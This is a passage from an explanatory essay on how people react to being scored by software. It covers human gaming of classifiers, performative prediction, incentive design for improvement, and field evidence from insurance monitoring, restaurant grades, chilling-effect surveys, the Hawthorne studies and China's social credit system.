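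The observer sees only the result, called *x*. In slides for *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik write the person's problem as choosing the *x* that maximizes

V(what the observer will infer from x, stakes) − C(x; natural action, gaming ability)

A high *x* can come from a high natural action or from gaming ability, and the observer can't tell which. When the stakes are low, hardly anyone games, so differences in *x* mostly reflect differences in natural actions. As the stakes rise, people who can game easily raise their *x* more than others do. The observer then learns more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

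The loan example gives a rough version of this, although it has a single pass mark where Frankel and Kartik allow a range of outcomes. If the value of the loan doubles to $2,000, the $20 group will buy up to 100 points and the $40 group up to 50, so the perfect bars are 700 and 650. The lender's unavoidable errors double from 25 to 50. If everyone paid $20 a point, a bar of 700 would eliminate the errors, and higher stakes would not make the lender less accurate. High stakes make the score less informative only because people differ in how easily they can game it.

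One organization's use of a score can also hurt another. If landlords start to check the credit scores that lenders use, a good score becomes worth more, people put more effort into gaming it, and lenders may get worse information. Frankel and Kartik describe this as a new kind of externality, meaning a harm to someone who had no part in the decision.

The best field test of the idea gives it mixed support. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) used a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between high- and low-income students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as one would expect if wealthier families paid for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did in college.

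The wider gap supports the argument that gaming is easier for some people than for others. The better predictions count against the simple claim that higher stakes make a score worse, but they fit the model, in which higher stakes make the score reveal more about gaming ability. A university forecasting college results may find that useful if the money or discipline behind test preparation also helps students after they enroll. A lender has less use for knowing who is good at timing credit card payments. Whether muddling harms a score therefore depends partly on whether people who are better at gaming also tend to have the quality the observer cares about.

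### What happens when the lender keeps retraining

A lender can move the bar straight to 650 only if it knows what gaming costs. In practice, organizations often wait until a model's predictions get worse and then refit it to newer data. In the loan example, suppose everyone pays $20 a point and there is one applicant at every score. With the bar at 600, 50 uncreditworthy people raise their scores to exactly 600, where there was already one creditworthy person. The lender notices that people with a score of 600 seldom repay and moves the bar to 601. Applicants follow it, so the lender moves it to 602, and so on.

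This chase ends at 625. By then the people bunched at the bar are 25 uncreditworthy applicants, who started between 575 and 599, and 26 creditworthy ones, who started between 600 and 625. Turning them all away would cause 26 errors and accepting them all causes 25, so the lender leaves the bar where it is. (625 is also the perfect bar for the $40 group, but only by coincidence.) A bar of 650 would be better, since it causes no errors. The lender never gets there because its data describe only how people respond to the present bar, and don't show that the creditworthy applicants would raise their scores to meet a much higher bar while the others dropped out.

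Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the general theory. They call a prediction performative if it changes the population it predicts, and they treat gaming as a special case. A model has settings *θ*, and D(θ) is the data that people produce once the model is in use. Retraining means repeating one step:

next θ = the θ′ that minimizes the average error on D(current θ)

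A model is stable if this step returns the same model, because it already fits the data it produces. The optimal model has the lowest error after people have responded to it. The two can differ, as 625 and 650 do.

Retraining is sure to settle down if people don't react too strongly. The exact condition involves three quantities. The population's sensitivity, *ε*, is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The strong convexity of the loss, *γ*, is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves upward around the best model, and the smoothness, *β*, limits how fast the slope of that curve can change when the data or the model changes. (Loss is the technical term for the measure of error.) Retraining converges when

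ε < γ / β

If two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the error curve by at most βεd. Since the curve bends at a rate of at least *γ*, its lowest point moves by no more than βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, every round brings the models closer, and they end up at the same stable point wherever they started.

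For example, if *γ* is 1 and *β* is 2, the sensitivity has to be below 0.5. At 0.25, each round at least halves the remaining distance, so no more than about 3% is left after five rounds. If people react more strongly than the limit allows, retraining may still settle, but it can also go back and forth forever. A traffic app that predicts a clear road may send so many drivers there that the road jams. When it then predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear.

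The theorem does not cover the loan example, because the lender's number of errors jumps when the bar moves instead of changing smoothly. It also does not cover most neural networks, because their error has many separate low points as their internal settings vary. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the second problem by treating the data as a response to the model's predictions instead of to its settings.

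Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable model is close to the optimal one when people react weakly, so in that case a designer loses little by just retraining. A stable model no longer needs updating, but people may still be gaming it, as they are at 625, where 25 uncreditworthy applicants get loans every time.

The optimal model can be worse for people than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. One of their mathematical examples fits this case. Suppose 70% of risky borrowers would default if the bank made no forecast or forecast a 50% chance of default, and each percentage point above 50% in the forecast adds a tenth of a point to the default rate. If the bank forecasts 70%, 72% default. If it retrains and forecasts 72%, 72.2% default, and the forecast soon settles at about that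 level. However, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 75%. It overstates the risk, but it raises the default rate to 72.5%, which makes borrowers slightly more predictable. A bank that judged its model only by its errors would therefore prefer the 75% forecast, even though it causes more defaults.

### People who misjudge odds and costs

In the basic model, everyone knows the rule and calculates correctly. Milli and colleagues themselves say that people are unlikely to respond so perfectly in practice. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead models applicants using prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. Its applicants depart from strict calculation in three ways.

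The first is loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In most of their experiments, Lv and colleagues weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If applicants feel the cost of gaming this way and nothing else changes, $20 a point feels like $45, and they will buy 22 points instead of 50. With the bar at 650, creditworthy people who score between 600 and 627 give up. The lender has protected itself against gaming that never happens and so turns away good applicants, which Lv and colleagues call over-defense.

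People also misjudge odds. They tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones, and Lv and colleagues use a standard formula for this:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the real chance of acceptance, w(p) is how likely it feels, and *γ* now sets the strength of the distortion. At their usual setting of 0.7, a 5% chance feels like about 11% and an 80% chance like about 68%. An applicant with little chance of acceptance may therefore spend too much on gaming, while one who is almost certain to be accepted may spend too little.

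The remaining departure is that people judge an outcome against a reference point, their rough idea of where they stand, so an applicant tries if she believes she is just short of the cutoff but not if she believes she is far below it.

Biases can also make people game the score more than the basic model predicts, which Lv and colleagues call under-defense. For example, if an applicant with a score of 590 is so afraid of rejection that she will spend $1,200 to get a loan worth $1,000, she can reach the cutoff of 650 that should have kept her out.

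Lv and colleagues used six datasets to compare a classifier trained to expect applicants who calculate correctly with one trained to expect biased applicants. When the simulated applicants were biased, the first classifier's accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points. On the credit data it fell from 76.1% to 69.5%, while the second classifier reached 82.4%. When applicants calculated correctly, the second classifier did about as well as the first on most datasets, but was about three points worse on the Adult dataset.

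These results show that a designer can lose a lot by assuming the wrong kind of applicant. They are much weaker evidence about which kind is real, because Lv and colleagues simulated the biased applicants using the same sort of biases they had built into their classifier. Lv and colleagues do cite two studies from 2025 as evidence that real people depart from strict calculation. A designer could in principle estimate the biases from data, but the method needs each person's features both before and after gaming. A lender usually sees only the score that arrives with the application.

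Lv and colleagues also drop the assumption that applicants can see the rule, and have them guess their chances from past outcomes. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, likewise starts from people's possibly mistaken beliefs about how a system works. This matters for the loan example because some applicants will not know that there is anything to game. If nobody games, a bar of 650 wrongly rejects the 50 creditworthy people between 600 and 649, which is as many errors as a bar of 600 makes when everybody games. Assuming applicants are spread evenly across the scores, every gamer pays $20 a point, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the higher bar is more accurate only if more than half of the applicants would game the score.

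## The view that scoring can make people better

The basic gaming model assumes that nothing people do to raise a score makes them more deserving. People who hold the improvement view reject this assumption. Ana can raise her score by taking a statistics course, and teachers and employers have long used assessment partly to get people to work harder. On this view, gaming is a sign that the score is badly designed, and the designer's job is to make honest effort the best way to get a good result.

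### Making study pay better than cheating

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a designer can do this. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The designer cannot see the actions, only the features they produce, such as marks. Each feature depends on effort like this:

F = f(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …)

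Here x₁ is the effort spent on the first action and α₁ is how much a unit of that effort adds. The function *f* always rises with effort, but it may rise more slowly as effort grows. The designer announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the person divides their effort among the actions to get the highest score.

Suppose a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of study raises both marks by 1 point. An hour of copying answers from the internet raises the homework mark by 3 points and does nothing for the test. If the two marks count equally, study adds 2 points an hour to the total and copying adds 3, so a student who cares only about the grade will copy. If the test counts three times as much as the homework, study adds 3 + 1 = 4 points and copying still adds 3, so the student will study. The same is true whenever the test is worth more than two-thirds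 of the grade. The teacher doesn't have to catch anyone copying, because only study raises the test mark.

Weighting a test heavily doesn't help if students can cheat on it too. Suppose an hour of study now raises each mark by 2 points, and an hour of cheating on either piece of work raises that mark by 3. With equal weights, study adds 4 points in total and cheating adds 3, so the student studies, even though cheating raises any one mark faster. If the test counts three times as much, study adds 8 points but cheating on the test adds 9, so the student cheats.

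Sometimes no weights make studying worthwhile. Suppose an hour of study raises each mark by only 1 point, while an hour of cheating still raises one of them by 3. A student can then replace an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating on the test and 20 minutes of copying homework. Both marks come out the same, so the student gets the same grade in 20 minutes less, however the teacher combines the marks.

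Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of swap is the only obstacle. If some mix of other actions produces marks at least as good for less effort, no monotone rule can get students to study. (A rule is monotone if better marks never lead to a worse result.) Otherwise, a linear rule, which adds up the marks with fixed weights, is enough, and a fast algorithm can find the weights. So a teacher who can't find weights that work will gain nothing from a more elaborate formula, and needs to make cheating harder or add a graded task, such as an oral exam, where studying helps and cheating does not.

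The same reasoning applies to review sites such as Yelp. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or pay people to check in at its address, but better food brings in both good reviews and customers. A site that ranks restaurants on both therefore gives them more reason to improve the food.

The model assumes that people respond perfectly and that the designer knows how much each action adds to each feature. It also leaves the designer to decide which effort is good. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child welfare risk score that counts a family's past use of public services. Parents who want a low score may avoid food stamps, which makes the family look safer and may leave the children worse off.

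### Knowing what causes what

A designer who wants people to improve has to know which actions lead to improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that this is harder than it sounds. Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and add to. Good engineers tend to have more contributions. This could be because contributing teaches people to program well, or because people who already program well enjoy contributing. If the company rewards contributions, applicants will make more of them either way, but they will become better engineers only if contributing teaches them to program well.

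Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule produces as

improvement = average true quality after people respond − average true quality before

They say a rule encourages improvement if this number is above zero, and gaming if it is not. To calculate it, the company has to know how applicants' skill would change if they changed their contributions, but its records show only that skill and contributions are correlated.

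The proof starts from a hypothetical program that takes such records, along with the cost of changing each feature, and either returns a rule that makes people improve or reports that none exists. Someone could give it the data on engineers and set the costs so that applicants can change only their contributions. The program would then return a rule if and only if contributions cause skill, so its answer would reveal the direction of cause and effect, which researchers generally cannot learn from observation alone. Anyone who can reliably design rules for improvement must therefore have already solved the problem of telling cause from effect.

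Designers can still solve it, for example by running experiments. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes using people's attempts to raise their scores as the experiment. If the company rewards contributions for a year and the new hires are no better, it has learned that contributions do not build skill. The drawback is that the company must reward some useless features along the way. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that such methods make their own assumptions about cause and effect, and that several work only for predicting a number, such as a grade average, not for yes-or-no decisions.

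A score can encourage improvement without measuring causes. An exam mark is a result of knowledge, not a source of it, yet exams get people to study when studying is the easiest way to raise the mark. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule uses only a feature that is a result, like an exam mark, and people still improve because faking the feature alone is harder than changing it together with its cause. A designer therefore needs to know how hard each way of raising the score is for people and what it does for them.

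### Why honesty may pay over several rounds

Cheating is often easier than improving. When it is, a person who faces a single decision will cheat, and the designer cannot prevent this by adjusting the classifier alone. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) study what changes when people face a series of decisions, as employees do when they move up through a company's job grades.

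Their model has a ladder of levels, each with a harder test and a larger reward than the one below. In every round, a classifier promotes the person, demotes them or, if it is too unsure to decide, leaves them where they are. The person can put effort into improving or gaming, and the classifier cannot tell the two apart. The effects of gaming disappear after one round. Real skill lasts, but some of it fades:

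skill next round = γ × (skill now + improvement)

In the main simulations, *γ* is 0.9, a unit of improvement takes 0.80 units of effort and a unit of gaming takes 0.75. A unit of improvement adds 1 to what the classifier sees in the first round, 0.9 in the second, 0.81 in the third and so on, for a long-run total of 10. A unit of gaming adds 1 and has to be repeated every round. For the same gain, gaming therefore takes less effort than improvement for a person who looks one round ahead, but much more for one who plans to stay.

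Huang and colleagues compare an honest person, who never games the score, with a cheater, who never improves. They prove that if each level is only slightly harder than the last, the honest person spends most of the time near the top, while the cheater's real skill falls toward zero. The steps have to be small because people stop trying when the next level is too far away, and their skill then fades. With small enough steps, the honest person can also end up better off than the cheater, even counting the effort. This fails if cheating takes far less effort than improving or if the rewards are very large.

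Occasional honest improvement can make classifiers less accurate. In simulations, people who improved in a small share of rounds and cheated in the rest reduced the classifiers' accuracy, because their gains in skill let them reach more levels and cheat there too.

The main proofs compare people who each stick to one policy and plan only one round ahead. Huang and colleagues also used a learning algorithm to search for the best long-term plan. The plans it found often used more improvement than gaming, even when improvement took more effort, especially when the steps were small. They don't settle how people who plan ahead would behave in general. The model also offers little reassurance in Ana's case, because her software interview happens only once.

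### Drivers with a device in the car

Car insurance provides some of the best field evidence that scoring can improve behavior, because insurers can see accidents as well as scores. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device tracked mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and drivers who scored well could get a discount when they renewed. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

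Drivers who accepted monitoring made 30% fewer claims while monitored than in later periods, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021). The average customer in the data filed about one liability claim every ten years, so a 30% drop would mean about three fewer claims a year for every hundred drivers. The drop is hard to explain as gaming. A driver might brake gently just to get a better score, but a liability claim involves a collision with someone else, who has a strong reason to report it. Some of the drop may have come from people driving less.

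Safer drivers were also more likely to sign up. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the change in behavior accounts for 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and that the rest existed before monitoring began. An insurer that simply compared the two groups would overstate the effect of monitoring by more than half. The 30% figure also applies only to volunteers, and few people volunteered. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid being monitored.

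The improvement did not last. The same drivers were less safe once the monitoring device was gone, which means they had become less careful.

Later work casts doubt on the usual explanation that drivers weigh the risks against the money. In *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, Yizhou Jin (2023), who co-wrote the monitoring study, used sensor data to track how often drivers held their phones. Phone use made accidents more likely, but drivers did not cut back when their insurance coverage changed or when bad weather made it more dangerous. A single text-message warning reduced phone use by 15%, and the reduction lasted. Jin concludes that many drivers are not paying attention to the risk. If so, monitoring may work partly by reminding people how they drive, and a reminder without a score might have some of the same benefit.

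### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to display in the window on a card. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results in this form. Researchers and officials have often cited the scheme as proof that a simple public score can raise quality, though it grades businesses rather than people and uses no software.

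*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. The cards also gave restaurants a financial reason to be clean. Hygiene scores had no effect on revenue before the cards, but afterward an A brought in 5% more than a B. Inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%.

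Nearly 30 places around the world, from New York to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared. Later research cast doubt on the hospital finding. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected data covering a much longer period and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the cards arrived. Its main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Illness was already falling across the region by 1998. That year, the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

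Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, yet the estimated effect was about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with its neighbors using a corrected model, the effect disappeared.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They accept that the drop is clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and is statistically insignificant in comparison with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

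Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on inspection scores and revenue, so restaurants probably did have a reason to seek better grades. But without the hospital data, it is hard to tell whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on a later project in San Francisco, where Yelp added a warning to the pages of restaurants with poor hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy from those restaurants fell by 9%, and the restaurants became less likely to get a second warning. The drop in repeat warnings suggests that they cleaned up, but it too depends on the inspectors' scores.

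### Whether scores build trust

Supporters of social credit scores, which rate people on their finances and conduct, say that people will deal more readily with strangers if they can see how trustworthy those strangers are. Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, tested this in three studies. Participants first answered questions about their education, finances, social status and moral behavior. Genevsky then gave some of them a score of A, B or C, which was supposedly based on their answers but was actually assigned at random.

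The first study, with 1,116 people recruited online, used a public goods game. In each round, four players decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to put into a shared account. The experimenter tripled the total and divided it equally, so if one player put in 10 cents, all four got 7.5 cents each. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns the most by giving nothing. Some participants played 10 rounds with everyone's scores visible, and others played first without scores and then with them.

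People gave less when they could see scores. They gave least to groups with low scores, and players with an A were the most sensitive to a group's scores. The share of people who gave nothing did not change significantly, so scores seem to have made people give smaller amounts rather than refuse outright. Participants who played both with and without scores always saw the scores second, so they could have become less generous just from playing longer. But Genevsky got the same result when comparing only each person's first set of rounds.

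In the second study, 773 students played a trust game. A sender with 10 credits chose how many to pass to a partner, the experimenter tripled them, and the partner decided how many to return. Senders passed 0.17 fewer credits on average when they could see scores, which is less than 2% of what they had. This is weak evidence of lower trust, because everyone played only one round without scores, and that round always came first. The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger. Senders passed more credits to high-scoring partners, and partners returned less to low-scoring senders than to higher-scoring senders who had passed the same amount.

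In the third study, 557 students rated players after seeing each player's score and how much that player had given in an earlier game. Players with low scores got worse ratings for the same behavior, and giving more improved their ratings less. Genevsky describes these biases as resistant to change, but the estimates suggest that good behavior still improved low scorers' ratings substantially. With each extra dollar given, the trustworthiness rating of a player with a C rose roughly three-quarters as much as that of a player with an A.

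These results count against the idea that showing people one another's scores makes them cooperate more. They are weaker evidence about whether people behave better in order to earn a good score. The scores were random and fixed, so participants could not change them by cooperating or being selfish. They also carried no real information, whereas an actual score might help people find honest partners. Genevsky cites earlier research in which information about reputation did increase cooperation in some settings. The stakes were small, and neither the online workers nor the students were representative of the wider population. A closer test of whether scoring improves behavior would let players earn their scores by how they treat one another, as the monitored drivers could earn a discount by driving carefully.

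## The view that scoring changes little

Silence, gaming and improvement all take effort, and skeptics have good reasons to think many people may carry on as before when software scores them. Researchers who measure how people react to being watched usually find small average effects, often using crude measures. Two famous examples of people changing under observation, the Hawthorne factory experiments and China's social credit system, are also less dramatic than most accounts suggest. Much of this evidence, like the evidence for chilling effects, is about watching people rather than scoring them.

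### How small the chilling effects are

In the six-week Swiss experiment by Festic and colleagues, articles about data collection lowered people's comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points, less than half the 0.36-point gap between women and men. The standard deviation of people's usual comfort levels was much larger, at 0.82 points.

In *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition*, Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2026) report similarly small differences from a survey of 898 Swiss internet users. They asked how often people noticed, thought about or discussed online data collection, and how often surveillance stopped them from searching for sensitive information, expressing opinions or sharing personal details. People who were one standard deviation above average in noticing data collection held back 0.12 to 0.18 points more on a five-point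 scale, depending on the activity. Models that also included privacy concerns, expected harm, age, gender and education explained only 13% to 17% of the differences in how much people held back.

The respondents had just taken part in the six-week experiment, so their answers are not independent confirmation. But Daoust-Braun and colleagues cite other studies with small effects, including a 2026 study by Meier and Masur that followed people over time.

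Many people may also post little simply because they feel little need to. In the survey, about 81% of respondents chose one of the two lowest options when asked whether they felt a need to express opinions online, while 87% felt a strong need to search for information.

Some studies find almost no change in behavior. Festic and colleagues summarize work by Maaß and colleagues on a German law against online hate speech, which critics might have expected to silence lawful speech too. In more than seven million comments on ten public Facebook pages, the share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but the number and tone of comments showed no further sign of self-censorship. In an experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behavior, and those who learned facts about it reported less chilling over time.

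### What crude measures do to the results

Poor measures can make an effect look larger than it is. Daoust-Braun and colleagues told respondents that surveillance deters some people from certain activities, then asked how often this applied to them. As in the earlier Swiss survey, this wording gives respondents a respectable reason for not posting.

Random error has the opposite effect and makes real relationships look weaker. The standard formula is

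observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than noise. If noticing surveillance and holding back truly correlated at 0.30, and each measure had a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.15. Small effects in surveys that use one question per behavior are therefore weaker evidence for the skeptics' view than they seem.

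*Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) describes an attempt to measure chilling effects better. The researchers collected possible questions from earlier studies and interviews, checked them with experts, had people think aloud while answering, and then tested the questions on 415 people. The full scale has 16 questions about surveillance by companies and 26 about surveillance by governments, with short versions of eight and nine questions that work just as well. The chilling effects of corporate and government surveillance overlap only partly, so researchers may learn little about fear of the state from a study of personalized advertising. A shared scale will make studies easier to compare, but it can't detect restraint that people don't notice in themselves.

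### Pictures of eyes

If merely feeling watched had a strong effect, even a picture of eyes might change what people do. In a well-known 2006 study, staff at a British university put more money in an honesty box for coffee when a picture of eyes hung above it than when the picture showed flowers. Other researchers later tested whether eye images affect donations, littering and voting.

The psychologist Stefanie Northover and her colleagues later pooled the results of the experiments on generosity in two meta-analyses. Northover explained for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that one covered how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) and the other whether they gave at all (27 experiments, 19,512 participants). Neither found a significant effect. *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity* (Fradera, 2016) gives the effect sizes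 as .03 for the amount and .13 for giving at all. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, so the effect on the amount was negligible.

Northover also noticed that different studies found the effect under different conditions. One found it only in men, and another only when the eyes appeared briefly. One found it when few people were around, and another when many were. We would expect contradictions like these if some of the positive results were flukes.

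The results for bad behavior are more favorable to the watching eyes effect. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that eye images reduced antisocial behavior by 35%. Daniel Nettle helped run the coffee study, so he has a stake in the argument. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), he adds that the generosity meta-analysis left out that study by design. He accepts that the effect is fragile in economic games, but thinks it may be real in some everyday settings and that more laboratory replications won't settle the matter.

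Northover herself, however, cites research in which people became more generous and helpful when they knew someone was watching. The failed experiments are a better guide to how people respond to a vague reminder of surveillance, such as a poster or a privacy notice, than to how they respond to a score that determines whether they get a loan.

### The Hawthorne experiments

Many textbooks say that people work harder whenever someone studies them, and call this the Hawthorne effect. The name comes from a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where researchers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 to see how it affected output. In the usual story, the women working there produced more after every change, even when the lights got dimmer.

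Nobody had properly analyzed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and experts believed the data were lost. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Output jumped on the days when the lighting changed, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. The engineers always worked on the lamps on Sunday, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output was very low on Saturdays and recovered every Monday.

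The longer trends are also weaker evidence than they first appear. In the second round of experiments, output in the room with changing lights peaked at about 20% above its starting level. Output also rose substantially in two other rooms, although those workers were no longer in the experiment. When the experiments paused for the summer, output fell in all three rooms, as it had the summer before, which suggests that the drop was seasonal and not caused by a loss of attention.

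Levitt and List did find weak signs of a subtler effect. In one of their calculations, output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began. Workers also responded more when researchers changed the lighting than when natural light changed. An effect that size could matter to a factory owner, but it is much smaller than the one in the legend. The workers also knew about each change in advance, which few people do when a company adjusts a scoring formula.

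### Electronic monitoring at work

Modern monitoring software comes closer to scoring, because it often turns keystrokes, calls or deliveries into numbers that a manager can compare. Employers usually buy it to raise performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers have more positive attitudes when employers monitor them more openly and less invasively. The final version of the study, published in 2022, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 results from 70 samples and also found no overall relationship between monitoring and performance.

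This is a bigger problem for the improvement view than for the others. An average near zero could mean that workers ignore the software, but the added stress suggests that many notice it. Monitoring might also help some workers and distract others, so the gains and losses cancel out. A worker can also change what she says in the staff chat without processing more or fewer parcels.

### China's social credit system

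China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, records and local projects. It does not give every citizen a national score that rises with good deeds and falls with bad ones, though people who want to show how far scoring can go often cite it as if it did.

The Supreme People's Court keeps the best-known blacklist, which names people who have not complied with court judgments, for example by refusing to pay a debt. They can lose the right to buy plane and high-speed train tickets. Regulators keep separate records for their own fields, such as tax and food safety, and many of these records concern companies. Cities have also run pilots, and a few, such as Rongcheng on the east coast, have given residents points.

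The Chinese central government's 2014 plan called for a national social credit system by 2020. By 2018, 43 cities had pilots with differing rules, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from a Stanford University center. Most of these local systems shared data between offices, did not track people in real time and made little use of advanced algorithms.

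A blacklist gives people much less reason to keep improving their behavior than a score does. Someone who pays her debts is not on the court's list and gains nothing by behaving still better. Most people in China have never had a universal score, so stories about the Chinese system are poor evidence that such a score makes a whole population conform.

The system can still be repressive. At least ten local governments have social credit rules for punishing petitioners and protesters, yet surveys find that almost 80% of Chinese citizens support social credit. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), whose work SCCEI summarizes, tested whether people support it partly because they don't know about such uses. In 2019, they surveyed 750 students at three elite Chinese universities. One group read about the system keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. A second group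 read about it punishing a citizen who had criticized the government, a third read about both uses, and a control group read about neither.

Students' support for social credit averaged 7.5 out of 10, and learning about its repressive use lowered that support by 12%. The drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media. Reading about public order did not raise support, perhaps because the students had already heard that argument many times. Of about 650 state media reports on social credit, only 2.8% were at all negative, and one contained a sentence about possible political repression.

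The experiment measured opinions rather than behavior, and its participants were elite students, who are not typical of the population. It may also understate the drop, because students who had just read that the system punishes critics had an extra reason not to criticize it in a survey.

Support also depends on what people think the system is for. *Protecting society from itself* (2026), from the University of Vienna, examines how people discussed the system on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Steinhardt and Göbel hand-coded more than 1,500 of almost 72,500 posts from 2014 to 2021. Most justifications presented surveillance as a cure for a society without norms. State-linked accounts often made this argument after an incident of dishonesty or rudeness angered people, and some private accounts repeated it. Posts about fraud and punishment drew more engagement, while criticism about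 privacy and control was scarce.

### Scores people do not know about

People can't adapt to a score they have never heard of. Even those who know about data collection may seldom think about it. The average respondent in the survey by Daoust-Braun and colleagues noticed data collection about once a month, and could act as usual the rest of the time.

People can adjust their behavior to a score only if they know it exists, know what affects it, and are able to act differently. Suppose a benefits office scores 1,000 people, and 200 of them know about the score. If half of those know that phoning the office raises their risk rating, and half of that group can call less often, only 50 people will change their behavior. Even if those 50 make 40% fewer calls, the total falls by just 2%, assuming everyone used to call equally often.

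Officials can weaken the incentive further by ignoring the score. CNAF's inspectors are free to do this, and a child welfare caseworker who sees a high risk score can still use her own judgment. If caseworkers mostly do so, a family has less to gain from a low score. But parents who think caseworkers follow the score may still avoid food stamps to keep it down.

For the same reason, people can respond to a score that doesn't exist, as Ana may have done when she deleted her post. A score can also do a lot of harm without changing anyone's behavior, since an employer can reject an applicant because of a score the applicant has never heard of.

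The skeptics' argument is weakest for scores that people know well and can make money from. Most Americans know they have a credit score, and the drivers who could earn an insurance discount drove more safely while they were monitored.

### What a small average can hide

The average in the Swiss experiment combines quite different reactions. Festic and colleagues estimate that individual effects on comfort with sharing opinions ranged from a fall of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, comfort fell by at least 0.34 points for about one person in six and stayed the same or rose for another one in six. Age, gender and education did not explain who reacted most, so the study does not show that chilling effects fall mainly on disadvantaged groups.

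A survey of the general public can also miss the effect on a small group with much more to fear. Suppose activists and journalists make up 2% of a population and post as much as other people. If they halve their posting while everyone else posts as before, the total falls by only 1%. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 20 of them. The activists who gave evidence to the United Nations belong to such a group.

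The experiment may understate the effect for everyone else too. Its participants had already lived with online data collection for years, so it measured only the effect of one more reminder of it. That effect could be small even if the years of data collection had already changed their behavior a lot. In follow-up discussions with 33 participants, some said they trusted the university and so held back less in the study than in everyday life, and none said they held back more.

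Defenders of the chilling view also argue that small effects add up when people face them every day. The total does grow, but the proportion may not. If reminders of surveillance lead someone to search for sensitive topics on 78 of every 100 occasions instead of 80, she will make 20 fewer searches over 1,000 occasions, but that is still only one in 40 of the searches she would have made. The proportion grows only if each reaction makes the next one stronger. The Swiss experiment found only a hint of this, and only for searching.

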